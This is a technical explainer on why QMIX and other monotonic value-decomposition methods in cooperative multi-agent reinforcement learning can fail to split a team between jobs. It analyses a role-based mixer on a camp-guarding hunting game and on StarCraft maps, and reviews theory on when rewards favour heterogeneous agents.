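# Where QMIX and other monotonic value decomposition fail in cooperative tasks that need a split team

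## Team-value learning, QMIX and tasks that need a split team

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and share one reward. QMIX, published in 2018 by a group mostly at the University of Oxford, is among the best-known methods for this setting. It learns a single value for the whole team by combining one score per agent, and it assumes that raising an agent's score never lowers the team's value. This assumption reduces the computation needed for training and lets each agent act on its own afterwards. But when part of the team has to do one job while the rest do another, QMIX is known to sometimes settle on a policy in which nobody does the job that looks less rewarding.

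### A shared reward and partial views

The usual formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes in full. The environment has a state $s$. At each time step, every agent $i$ picks an action $u_i$, and these form the joint action $\mathbf{u}$. The state and joint action determine the probability of each next state and a single reward $r(s,\mathbf{u})$ for the whole team. Each agent then receives its own observation. One observation seldom reveals the state, so the agent chooses its actions using a history $\tau_i$ of its past observations and actions. A joint policy gives each agent a rule for making this choice. The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards after a discount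 factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the later ones.

Agents can't tell from the shared reward which of them earned it. If eight agents act and the team receives one point, the agent that scored and an agent that stood still receive the same reward.

Training usually happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history. Once deployed, each agent has only its own history. This arrangement is called centralised training for decentralised execution, and Amato describes it as the most common one in the field. In practice, this lets networks that are needed only during training use information the agents will not have when they act.

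### From independent learners to a summed team value

The simplest method, independent Q-learning, gives each agent its own Q-learner. Q-learning is a single-agent method that estimates the return from each action, and moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment. Because the teammates are learning too, that environment keeps changing, and Q-learning loses its guarantee of convergence. Amato points out that the agent's estimate then amounts to an average over whatever its teammates did during training. The method still does well often enough to be used as a baseline.

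The opposite approach is to learn one central value estimate for every joint action. This avoids the problem of each agent's environment changing as its teammates learn, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Eight agents with seven actions each have 5,764,801 joint actions. An agent that sees only its own history also cannot use the central estimate to choose its own action.

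Value decomposition networks, or VDN, which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, take a middle course. VDN learns a team value $Q_{tot}$, the estimate of the team's future reward for a joint action, but restricts it to a sum of agent values $Q_i$, each of which depends on one agent's history and action:

$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u})=\sum_i Q_i(\tau_i,u_i)$$

Only the sum of the agents' values has to match the team's return. Each agent's value ranks that agent's actions but predicts nothing by itself. Because the terms of a sum do not interact, the best joint action is the one in which each agent takes its own highest-valued action. For the eight agents above, finding it takes 56 look-ups instead of nearly six million.

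A sum is a tight restriction, though, and Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, built a small two-agent game to show where it breaks. In the first step, agent 1 chooses between two follow-up games. One pays 7 whatever the agents do. The other pays 0 if both choose action A, 1 if they choose differently, and 8 if both choose B. The right plan is to enter the second game and play B and B. The agents acted at random throughout training, so every joint action came up and only the form of the team value could cause an error. For the second game, the two methods learned these team values:

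| Joint action | True reward | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| One A, one B | 1 | 2.31 and 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Both B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN adds up the agents' individual values, so it cannot represent a game that rewards matching actions with 0 or 8 and differing actions with 1. In a sum, the two rewards for matching actions would have the same total as the two for differing actions, but here the totals are 8 and 2. VDN's closest fit puts the top reward at about 6.5, so VDN wrongly chose the other game, which always gives 7, while QMIX earned 8.

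### The QMIX mixer

QMIX replaces the sum with a mixer, a small neural network that takes the agent values as input and outputs the team value. With one hidden layer, as in the 2018 experiments, the formula is

$$Q_{tot}=b(s)+\sum_k v_k(s)\,\sigma\Big(c_k(s)+\sum_i w_{ik}(s)\,Q_i(\tau_i,u_i)\Big)$$

Here $k$ runs over the hidden units (32 of them in the StarCraft experiments), $w_{ik}$ and $v_k$ are weights, $c_k$ and $b$ are biases, and $\sigma$ is the exponential linear unit, an increasing function. The weights must be zero or more, but the biases may take any sign.

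The mixer's weights also depend on the global state $s$. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, take $s$ as input and output the weights, with an absolute-value step that keeps them non-negative. Rashid and colleagues chose this design so that the team value could rise or fall with any feature of the state. If the state were fed into the mixer alongside the agent values, the non-negative weights would let the team value move in only one direction as a feature increased. With hypernetworks, an agent's value can count heavily in one state and hardly at all in another.

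Differentiating the formula gives the property on which the method depends:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}=\sum_k v_k\,\sigma'(\cdot)\,w_{ik}\;\ge 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i$$

Every factor in the derivative of the team value with respect to an agent value is zero or more, so the team value never falls when an agent value rises. A mixer with this property is monotonic. VDN's sum is the special case in which this derivative is always 1.

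Monotonicity lets each agent choose its action alone. Starting from any joint action, if agent 1 switches to its own highest-valued action and the others keep theirs, $Q_1$ does not fall, so the team value does not fall. The same holds as each remaining agent switches in turn. The result is the greedy joint action, in which every agent takes its highest-valued action, so no joint action has a higher team value than the greedy one. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version of the QMIX paper, states this as a theorem.

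For training, QMIX stores past episodes, draws a batch of $b$ time steps from them and minimises the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{b}\big(y_j-Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u},s;\theta)\big)^2,\qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{\mathbf{u}'}Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}',\mathbf{u}',s';\theta^-)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the trainable parameters, $\theta^-$ for an older copy of them that keeps the target steady, and primes mark the next time step. The target calls for a maximum over all joint actions, and monotonicity makes it cheap: each agent finds its own best action, and the mixer evaluates the result once. The only reward in the formula is the team's. The error flows back through the mixer to each agent's network in proportion to the derivative above, and this is how an agent gets its share of the credit. After training the mixer can go. Each agent keeps its own network and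 picks its highest-valued action.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave a name to what VDN and QMIX both aim for. Agent values satisfy the individual-global-max condition, or IGM, if the agents' own best actions, taken together, form the joint action with the highest team value:

$$(u_1^*,\dots,u_n^*)=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}}Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u}),\qquad\text{where } u_i^* \text{ is the action with the highest } Q_i$$

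IGM concerns only the best joint action, while monotonicity also restricts the order of the others, so monotonicity is sufficient for IGM but not necessary. In a two-agent game from the 2020 article, the reward is 2 if both agents choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 1 if their choices differ. Each agent does better by matching the other's action, so no monotonic mixer can reproduce all four rewards. Agent values that rank B first still satisfy IGM, and QMIX does find the best joint action, in which both agents choose B. A poor fit to the rewards therefore doesn't always lead to a wrong choice, though it does with some other payoffs.

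### Shared networks and random moves

Most implementations of QMIX use parameter sharing, in which one network serves all the agents. Every agent's experience trains the same weights, which speeds up learning. The agents differ only in their inputs, which are their own observations and, usually, an identity number. According to the 2020 article, the number allows the agents to have different policies. Without it, two agents with the same history get the same agent values and make the same greedy choice.

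The other standard ingredient is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which each agent acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes its greedy action. In the 2018 StarCraft experiments, $\varepsilon$ fell linearly from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 time steps and stayed there. Each agent draws its random moves independently, so nothing in the scheme makes several agents try something new together.

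### How QMIX became the standard baseline

The 2018 experiments used small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with one agent per unit and a scripted opponent. On six maps, with 20 training runs per method, QMIX did best overall, though VDN matched it on the map with eight marines on each side. Independent Q-learning never learned to win consistently. On the two maps with the most varied armies, VDN did worse than even a simple script in which each unit shoots at the nearest enemy. Two years later, Rashid and colleagues turned the battles into a public benchmark of 14 scenarios, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, and released a code library that included QMIX and its main rivals. QMIX also had the highest average win rate on the benchmark. Because the benchmark and code were both freely available, QMIX was the obvious baseline for later work.

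Amato now ranks QPLEX, a later method that can represent a wider range of team values, among the best performers in centralised training. VDN now serves mostly as a baseline.

The StarCraft results are weak evidence about split teams. On the map with two Stalkers and three Zealots, QMIX learned a division of labour in which the Zealots blocked the enemy's path while the Stalkers fired from a safe distance. But the two kinds of unit had different strengths, and the observations included unit types, so the agents had both a reason and a means to behave differently. When the same group later inspected trained mixers on two of the benchmark's scenarios, they found them close to linear at almost every time step. Those battles seem to have seldom required the kind of interaction between agents that a weighted sum would miss.

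### A team that has to split

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Transfer Role Assignment Across Team Sizes*, designed a grid game in which agents start out identical and have to divide the work of hunting prey and guarding camps. An agent that catches prey by hand leaves the map, but one that first collects arrows can shoot all the prey in its sight and keep hunting. If a prey steps into a camp, the game ends and the team receives −5. To prevent this, an agent has to pick up a defence tool, enter the camp and stay there. One prey heads straight for a camp and arrives after three steps, so the team can't avoid guarding the camps by shooting all the prey first. A good team sends some agents to the camps and the rest after the prey. On the harder maps, with eight agents and three camps, QMIX got stuck on worse policies.

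In the ordinary version of the hunting game, every agent can do the same thing, and the team improves as each agent gets better at it. Concentrating fire on one enemy in StarCraft works the same way. When the map has camps, getting better at a single job eventually stops helping. However skilled the eight agents are, they lose if they all hunt and a prey enters a camp, and they kill nothing if they all guard. The team needs agents with the same starting abilities to do both jobs at once, so the value of an agent's choice depends on what its teammates choose. The first guard at a camp keeps the game going, while a second guard there adds nothing and leaves the team with one fewer hunter.

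Guarding also earns no reward of its own. A kill is rewarded immediately, but guarding adds to the team's reward only by giving teammates time to kill prey later. Similarly, when some agents must hold a position while others explore or attack, the holders contribute by making the others' gains possible.

A QMIX team can fail to split for three reasons. First, the agents may be unable to act differently. If they share one network and two of them feed it the same inputs, both will guard or both will hunt, however well the network is trained. Second, the mixer may be unable to fit the reward. Suppose two agents stand beside an empty camp and only one of them should step in. Each agent's better action depends on what the other does at that moment. A monotonic mixer can only approximate such a reward, and the approximation sometimes ranks guarding below hunting for both agents. Third, exploration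 may never reach the split. If the agents hardly ever keep guards in place and hunters at work long enough to collect the reward, the stored episodes contain no evidence that splitting earns more reward, so a better mixer would not help.

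## What the failure looks like: camps left undefended

Nguyen and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia designed the hunting game with camps, which shows the failure well. They trained QMIX on it alongside a method that did learn to split the team, then plotted where every agent had gone. There is little doubt that QMIX failed, but the reason is much less clear because the winning team differed from the QMIX team in several ways at once.

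### The rules, and what each plan is worth

In this game, agents need arrows to shoot and a defence tool to guard. If a prey gets into a camp, the episode ends with a reward of −5. Every agent has the same seven actions: four moves, Stay, Catch and Skill-act. Catch kills a prey in a neighbouring cell and takes the agent off the map. An archer uses Skill-act to shoot and stays in play.

Nguyen and colleagues use the name "smart prey" for the one that reaches a camp after three steps and so makes guards necessary.

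The smallest map has four agents, two camps and 28 prey, so the value of each plan is easy to estimate. Let $g$ be the reward for one kill, ignore discounting, and suppose one of the prey is smart.

| Joint policy | What happens | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| All four catch by hand | Each agent kills one prey and leaves the map | At most $4g$, less 5 if a prey reaches a camp |
| All four collect arrows | The smart prey enters a camp after three steps | $g$ times the kills so far, less 5 |
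| All four guard | No prey enters a camp and no prey dies | 0 |
| Two guard, two collect arrows | The archers have the whole episode to shoot | Up to $28g$ |

Only the last plan gives the archers enough time, because two agents give up hunting to guard the camp. An agent with a defence tool can still use Catch, so a guard with a prey beside it can collect $g$ at once, but the guard then vanishes from the map and leaves the camp empty. Guards can also walk out. A guard therefore has to rank staying above hunting at every step.

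### A mixer with roles

The rival method keeps the two-layer form of the QMIX mixer and changes where the first layer's weights come from. The weight of agent $i$ in hidden unit $k$ becomes

$$ w_{ik}=\frac{e^{z_k(o_i)}}{\sum_j e^{z_k(o_j)}}$$

Here $o_i$ is agent $i$'s observation, and $z_k(o_i)$ is a score that a small network computes from that observation alone. The fraction on the right is a softmax, which turns the agents' scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Nguyen and colleagues call each of the $K$ hidden units a role and interpret $w_{ik}$ as the probability of selecting agent $i$ for role $k$. If three agents score 2, 0 and 0 for a role, their shares are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. When the team value is wrong, the part of the correction that passes through this role is about seven times as strong for the first agent as for either of the others.

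Each role's shares add up to 1 across agents, so one agent can hold a large share of several roles and another a small share of all of them. No unit has a label such as "guard" or "archer". Because agents act without the mixer after training, the roles can affect an agent's behaviour only through the corrections it received while learning.

The role mixer's first layer does not depend on team size. It applies the same scoring network to one observation at a time, so a layer trained with four agents also works with eight. QMIX's hypernetwork outputs a row of weights for each agent, which fixes the number of agents in advance.

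### Different horizons for different roles

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that roles also differ in how far ahead they have to look, since a kill pays at once and guarding pays only later. They therefore added a term to the training loss, the long-short term rewarded roles regulariser (LSTRR):

$$\mathcal{R}^{(t)}=\frac{1}{K_2}\sum_{k=1}^{K_2}\big(Q_k^*-R_k\big)^2,\qquad R_k=\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-t}\gamma_k^{\tau}\,r^{(t+\tau)}$$

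$Q_k^*$ is the output of role $k$'s hidden unit, $T$ is the last time step of the episode, and $R_k$ is the reward that the team collected from step $t$ onwards, discounted at a rate specific to that role. The discount factors decrease from the first role to the last, and $K_2$ is half the number of roles, rounded up. A reward of 1 that arrives 20 steps from now adds 0.82 to $R_k$ if $\gamma_k=0.99$ but only 0.01 if $\gamma_k=0.8$, so a role with the lower discount factor in effect learns only about the next few steps.

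All these targets use the same team reward. The long-horizon role is tied to guarding only in that an agent whose value depends on distant rewards may come to do more of it. The targets also come from what the team actually did, so from an episode without guards, even the role with the longest horizon learns only what happens when nobody guards.

### Demonstrations first, then the larger team

Training had two phases. In the first, the role team practised on the small map with four agents, two camps and 28 prey, with 50 demonstrations of good play. The loss in this phase included a supervised term,

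$$\mathcal{L}_{sup}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p(a_i=\hat a_i\mid o_i)$$

which is smallest when each of the $N$ agents gives a high probability to the demonstrated action $\hat a_i$. At the end of this phase the four agents defended both camps and captured all the prey. In the second phase Nguyen and colleagues moved the networks to maps with eight agents, dropped the supervised term, and let the team learn from the shared reward with the same kind of squared error that QMIX uses.

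### Results on the eight-agent maps

The first test used eight maps of moderate difficulty. Only the four even-numbered maps have camps, two on each. On map 6, the role team reached the best behaviour sooner than the QMIX team. On map 4, the QMIX team never reached it, and its reward stayed clearly lower than the role team's. Nguyen and colleagues also report that QMIX could not find the best behaviour on maps with different object positions or numbers of prey.

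On the harder map with three camps, where QMIX got stuck, the role-based team learned to defend all three camps first and then capture all the prey.

Nguyen and colleagues published these comparisons as learning curves. In the text, they don't give final rewards, the number of steps needed to reach a given reward, or the number of training runs per curve, so the size of the gap and how much it varies between runs remain uncertain. The odd-numbered maps, which have no camps, could also have served as a control. If QMIX kept up on those maps and fell behind on the even-numbered ones, the need for guards would be the likely cause, but the two maps they single out in the text both have camps.

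Visitation maps, which show how often each of the eight agents stood on each cell, are the best evidence of how the teams behaved. After about 200,000 training steps, the QMIX agents had not learned to defend the camps. In the role team, agents 0, 3 and 4 kept returning to the camps, while the other five collected arrows and moved together to hunt. The maps are much more informative than a low reward, since a team can also score badly because its archers are slow or its guards arrive late.

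Nguyen and colleagues also plotted the first-layer weights of each agent in two dimensions, and found agents 0, 3 and 4 in one cluster and agents 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 in another. They write that the first cluster collects arrows and the second defends, but in the next sentence they call agent 3 a defender, and in the caption of the visitation maps they write that agents 0, 3 and 4 should defend. The first description must have the roles reversed, because agents 0, 3 and 4 start near the defence tools and the camps, and the visitation maps show them there.

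The clusters are weaker evidence of a division of labour than they look, because an agent's weights in the role mixer depend on its observation. Agents that start near the camps would get different weights from the others even if all eight went on to hunt.

### What the ablation adds

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the regulariser on the three-camp map. They deliberately cut their method's mixing layer from the 16 units used in earlier runs to 8, which made it perform about as badly as QMIX, whose mixer also had 8 units in this comparison. Adding the regulariser brought performance back up.

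Their description implies that the earlier results on the hunting maps came without the regulariser. On those maps, the softmax weights and pre-training were enough to win if the mixer was wide enough. With 8 units they were not, and the team won only with the regulariser, a loss term that makes some roles look further ahead. This is the most controlled comparison in the study, but it isn't perfectly clean, because turning on the regulariser also changes the mixer's structure so that it adds up the outputs of the first $K_2$ roles before the last layer.

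### Buildings to defend in StarCraft

The same study applied the idea to StarCraft II. In the standard benchmark, described in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), an episode ends when one army is dead or time runs out. A team can win by fighting well in one place and has nothing to guard except its own units. Nguyen and colleagues gave both sides buildings and ended the game when either side lost all of them. Enemy marines start close to the team's buildings, so some of the team's marines have to stay home while others attack.

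| Map | Learning team | Enemy team | Buildings per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m_vs_4m_buildings | 3 marines | 4 marines | 1 |
| 5m_vs_6m_buildings | 5 marines | 6 marines | 2 |
| 9m_vs_10m_buildings | 9 marines | 10 marines, 2 of them always on guard | 3 |

The role team trained on the three maps from smallest to largest. The baselines were QMIX, ROMA (which learns roles inside the agents' own networks) and DyMA-CL (which transfers the agents' policy network from small teams to larger ones). With the horizon regulariser, the role team had a higher win rate than all three on the five-marine and nine-marine maps. Without the regulariser, it could not learn the nine-marine map at all.

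DyMA-CL is the most useful of these comparisons because it also trained with small teams first. It did well with them but fell behind after the move to a larger team. The role team without its regulariser also failed despite training on the smaller maps, so practice on easier maps is not sufficient by itself, at least in these battles.

Nguyen and colleagues found that on MMM2, a standard benchmark map with a mixed army, neither ROMA nor ROMA with the new mixer learned to win within 2 million steps. When some ROMA agents had died and a win had become unlikely, the survivors withdrew to a corner out of the enemy's sight. This kept them alive and made the episodes longer, but it filled the training data with time steps in which nothing happened. With the new mixer, all the agents stayed in the fight.

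### The winner was monotonic too

QMIX failed on these maps, and its monotonic mixer is an obvious possible explanation, but the mixer Nguyen and colleagues propose is monotonic too. They mention in their review of earlier work that monotonicity can prevent a mixer from representing the best team value. In their own mixer, the first-layer weights are softmax shares, which are always positive, and the second-layer weights $v_k$ must be zero or more, so the team value never falls when an agent value rises. The version with the regulariser is also monotonic, because adding up some of the role outputs preserves monotonicity.

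The role mixer can't represent more than QMIX can. In the formal model that Nguyen and colleagues use, the state determines each agent's observation, so the role mixer's weights are non-negative functions of the state, just like QMIX's. Given the same agent values, a sufficiently wide QMIX mixer could produce any team value that the role mixer produces. Rashid and colleagues had already written in 2020 that the class of value functions is exactly the same as long as the mixing weights are non-negative. They were discussing SMIX(λ), another variant, whose designers believed that it could represent more than QMIX.

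A team with a monotonic value function learned to guard and hunt on these maps, so at least one such function has the split as its greedy joint action. QMIX therefore did not fail for lack of a suitable monotonic function.

This doesn't fully rule out monotonicity as a cause, though. The role team's agents already knew how to guard when they started on the eight-agent maps, so its mixer only had to preserve that behaviour. A QMIX team trained from scratch learns from episodes in which most agents do something other than guard, and a monotonic fit to those episodes may rank guarding below hunting. The restriction could therefore hinder a team while it is learning to split, even if it does no harm once the team has learned to.

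### What else differed

Pre-training is the largest difference. On the hunting maps, Nguyen and colleagues describe demonstrations and small-team practice only for their own model, and they note that QMIX cannot transfer its mixer between team sizes. The QMIX team therefore probably started the eight-agent maps with untrained networks. If so, the finding that the role team learned faster doesn't count its 50 demonstrations or the training steps it had already completed on the small map.

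The other settings were unusual for QMIX. *MA-JEPA* (2026), which uses QMIX as a baseline, lists values typical of recent work. The table compares them with those from Rashid and colleagues' 2018 experiments and those Nguyen and colleagues report.

| Setting | Nguyen and colleagues | Rashid and colleagues, 2018 | *MA-JEPA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate ε | 0.15 to 0.05 | 1.0 to 0.05 | 1.0 to 0.05 |
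| Steps over which ε falls | 50,000 on the small task, 100,000 on the target task | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Identity number in each agent's input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden units in the mixer | 16, or 8 in the ablation | 32 | 32 |

A starting ε of 0.15 is very low for an untrained team, though it makes sense for agents that already know what to do. Untrained agents would follow their arbitrary initial preferences most of the time from the first step. Nguyen and colleagues list one schedule and don't say whether the QMIX team used it. If it did, QMIX had a serious handicap unrelated to the mixer.

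In other work, QMIX did better when ε fell more slowly. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that letting ε fall over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised QMIX's win rate by 38% on one very hard StarCraft map and by 23% on another. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) found that the default of 50,000 steps was too short for QMIX agents to discover the rare rewards in a delivery task, and used 5 million in its final configuration.

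Leaving out the identity number removes one way for agents with a shared network to come to behave differently. The omission probably mattered less here than the exploration rate, because the agents start on different cells and so see different things from the first step.

The study is good evidence that a QMIX team can end up leaving camps undefended, and that a team with the same monotonic restriction can avoid this. It doesn't establish which difference between the teams was decisive. The results don't show that monotonic mixers cannot split a team, and a reader who concludes that they do might replace the mixer when the task only needed a longer exploration schedule.

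### Recognising the failure in a training run

The problem is seldom visible from the return alone. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) compared nine learning methods, including QMIX, on a task in which agents divide up jobs scattered over a grid. If several agents chose the same job, the nearest one kept it and the others lost a turn. In 121 of 276 comparisons between pairs of methods, the returns were within 1% of each other, and in 38 of those, one team lost at least twice as many turns this way as the other. Leaving camps open usually lowers the return more noticeably, but if the penalty is small or prey seldom reach the camps, the return may look acceptable for a long time.

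The following signs are more specific. The first three come directly from what the QMIX team did in the hunting game, and the rest come from how QMIX works.

1. Camps stay empty. For each camp, record the fraction of time steps with a guard inside, and draw a visitation map for each agent separately. Team averages mislead here. Eight agents that each spend three eighths of their time in camps have the same average as three permanent guards and five hunters.

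2. Episodes end early, and always in the same way. In the hunting game this means a reward of −5 shortly after the start. On the building maps it means losing the last building while marines are still alive elsewhere. It helps to log the cause of every ending as well as the length of the episode.

3. The return levels off near the value of a policy with only one job. A script in which every agent hunts provides the reference. If the trained team does about as well as the script and no better, further training has probably improved its hunting and nothing else.

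4. Agents stop picking up the equipment for the unpaid job. In the hunting game this is the defence tool. The count tends to fall before the return shows anything, and it is cheap to log.

5. Guarding appears early in training and fades as ε falls. Random moves put an agent in a camp now and then, so some guarding at high ε means little. What matters is whether any of it survives when the agents follow their own values.

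6. Every agent ranks guarding below hunting, including the one that stands next to an empty camp with the tool in hand. Compare the two agent values within that agent, over many such situations.

All of these measurements need exploration switched off. With eight agents and ε at 0.05, at least one agent draws a random action on about one step in three, and a guard that randomly leaves its camp can lose an episode that the greedy joint action would have won. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) similarly defines a coordination failure as the team falling short of its shared objective although each agent acts greedily by its own value estimates.

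However, their test for such failures should not be applied to QMIX without changes. It compares each agent's highest action value and flags a starting position when these values are far apart. This worked in most of their experiments with plain deep Q-learners, because those agents all estimate the same shared return, so a large gap means at least one of them is wrong. QMIX's agent values are not individual estimates of the return, so a guard with a value of 2 and a hunter with a value of 40 may both be well trained.

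*MEAL* (2025), a benchmark based on the cooking game Overcooked, describes a similar-looking failure called "role collapse", in which one agent earns enough by working alone and the other never acquires a useful job. Counting idle agents will detect role collapse, but it will miss the failure in the hunting game, where all eight agents may be busy and still leave the camps open.

A team can also fail in the opposite way, by guarding well and hardly hunting. A single metric can miss this kind of failure, as in a warehouse task that Cardei and colleagues studied. One method's robots almost never blocked each other, with 0.16% of movements cancelled, but they made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. Another method's robots blocked each other 14 times as often but made 2.7 deliveries. Plots for a split team should therefore always show camp occupancy and the number of kills together, from the same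 evaluation episodes.

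## Check that the task rewards a split and that the agents can make one

A QMIX team may leave its camps open because of the task or the agents' setup rather than poor learning. In some tasks, a team whose agents all act alike can earn as much as any split team. In others a split earns more, but the agents share a network and receive the same inputs, so no mixer can make them act differently. Both possibilities are easy to rule out, and it makes sense to do that before changing the mixer or the exploration schedule.

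### Which rewards favour a split

At the University of Cambridge, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out which team rewards favour agents that behave differently. In their model, $N$ agents divide their effort among $M$ jobs. Agent $i$ puts effort $r_{ij}$ into job $j$. Its efforts are never negative and add up to at most 1. Effort can stand for anything the environment can measure, such as how close an agent is to a goal. The team reward has two layers:

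$$R=U\big(T(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\;\dots,\;T(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\big)$$

The inner function $T$ turns the agents' efforts on one job into a score for that job, and the outer function $U$ combines the job scores into the team's reward. Both functions are symmetric and non-decreasing in their inputs.

The heterogeneity gain is $\Delta R=R_{het}-R_{hom}$, where $R_{het}$ is the best reward when each agent may divide its effort in its own way and $R_{hom}$ is the best reward when all agents must divide it identically.

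Suppose eight agents have to protect three camps. One guard is enough for a camp, so a camp's score is the largest effort that any agent puts into it, and $T$ is the maximum. The team succeeds only if every camp holds, so $U$ is the minimum. If effort is divisible, identical agents do best by giving a third of their effort to each camp, and the team scores 1/3. A split team puts one full-time guard in each camp and scores 1, so the gain from splitting is 2/3. If effort is all-or-nothing, identical agents all guard the same camp and leave the other two empty. They score 0, so the gain is 1.

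The hunting game is closer to the all-or-nothing case, because a guard protects a camp only while inside it. The calculation also leaves out the five remaining agents, which can hunt in the meantime.

Small changes to the reward can remove the gain. The table applies the formulas of Amir and colleagues to the same eight agents and three camps.

| Outer function | Inner function | Meaning for the camps | Gain, divisible effort | Gain, all-or-nothing effort |
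|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Maximum | One guard is enough, and every camp must hold | 2/3 | 1 |
| Mean | Maximum | One guard is enough, and each camp saved counts | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Minimum | Mean | More guards protect better, and the weakest camp decides | 0 | 1/4 |
| Mean | Mean | More guards protect better, and each camp counts | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | Any of the three | Only the best-guarded camp counts | 0 | 0 |
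| Any of the three | Minimum | A camp is only as safe as its least committed agent makes it | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, eight agents that each spend a third of their effort on every camp do as well as any split. If each agent must put all its effort into one camp, the best split is three, three and two, which gives the least-guarded camp a quarter of the team.

### The curvature test

Whether other reward functions favor a split team depends on whether they give a higher result for concentrated or evenly spread effort. Suppose two agents put a total effort of 1 into a job. One agent can do all of it, (1, 0), or they can share it equally, (0.5, 0.5). A function is Schur-convex if a more unequal distribution of the same total never lowers its value, and Schur-concave if a more unequal distribution never raises it. The maximum is Schur-convex, and gives 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5).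 The minimum is Schur-concave, and gives 0 and 0.5. A plain sum gives 1 for each pair and is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave.

Many rewards have the form $\sum_i g(r_i)$, where $r_i$ is agent $i$'s effort. Such a reward is Schur-convex if $g$ is convex, like $r^2$, and Schur-concave if $g$ is concave, like $\sqrt r$.

Amir and colleagues proved three results for divisible effort:

- If the inner function is Schur-concave, the gain is zero for any outer function. Starting from any split, the agents can share each job's total effort evenly. No job's score falls, and the agents now act identically.
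- If the inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the outer function strictly increases with every job score, the gain is positive, unless the best identical teams put everyone on a single job. The argument runs the other way: concentrating each job's total effort in fewer agents raises its score.
- If the job scores always add up to the same total and the outer function is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero, because sending everyone to one job already makes the scores as unequal as they can be.

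A split therefore gives a higher reward when each job benefits from concentrated effort and the team needs all the jobs done. The camp reward is an extreme case and doesn't meet the strict conditions of the second result. Its maximum doesn't change when effort moves between two agents below the top one, and its minimum doesn't change when a camp that is already safer than the weakest improves. Amir and colleagues therefore derived the gains for minimum, mean and maximum case by case.

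The gain can be zero even in a task that seems to call for specialists. In the Colonel Blotto game, several commanders on one side spread their troops over battlefields against a fixed opponent. A battlefield's outcome depends only on the total number of troops there, so two commanders who each send half a unit do as well as one who sends a whole unit, and the gain is zero. In level-based foraging, a grid game in which agents collect food, an item may need $L$ agents at once. If all items have the same level, the gain is positive once the team can form two groups of $L$. By the same reasoning, eight agents would still gain from splitting over camps that need two guards each, because they can form four pairs.

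### Whether learning teams collect the gain

A positive gain means that a better split exists, but a learning team could still miss it. Amir and colleagues therefore trained two teams with MAPPO, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of choosing the action with the highest learned value. One team had a separate network for each agent and the other had a single shared network. They took the difference in reward as the measured gain.

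Each reward structure was run nine times, for 12 million steps each, in a one-step game with four agents, four jobs and no observations. With all-or-nothing effort, the measured gains for the three structures that should favour a split were 1, 0.75 and 0.25, exactly as calculated. With divisible effort, the two positive gains were 0.69 and 0.72, slightly below the calculated 0.75.

The same reward structures paid off in tasks that take many steps, although the sizes of the gains changed:

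| Task | Minimum of maxima | Mean of maxima | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents move to two goals | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | At most 0.01 for the other seven combinations |
| Two chasers catch two runners | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | 1.68 ± 0.24 for the minimum of means, and about zero or below for the rest |
| Two footballers handle the ball and an opponent | 1.76 ± 0.72 | 1.18 ± 0.11 | 0.01 ± 0.07 and −0.08 ± 0.73 for two controls |

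In the goal task, agents with a shared network drove to the midpoint between the goals and covered neither, while agents with separate networks took one goal each. The football result is encouraging for attack-and-defence tasks, because the two-layer reward was only part of the total reward. The mean-of-maxima result in the chasing task is too noisy to be strong evidence.

Amir and colleagues also ran a chase with eight chasers and three runners, the same numbers as in the camp example. Separate networks gained 1.24 ± 0.62 and 0.11 ± 0.08 over a shared network under the two reward structures that should favour a split, but did worse than the shared network under three controls, with gains between −0.20 and −3.71. According to the researchers, separate networks need more time to find a policy in which everyone does the same thing. In the one-step game with eight agents and eight jobs, one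 reward that required all agents to choose the same job gave a gain of −0.75 instead of 0.

A further test used an algorithm that tuned the reward to maximize the measured gain. In the goal task, the algorithm made the inner function more convex and the outer function more concave, even when it started from the opposite setting.

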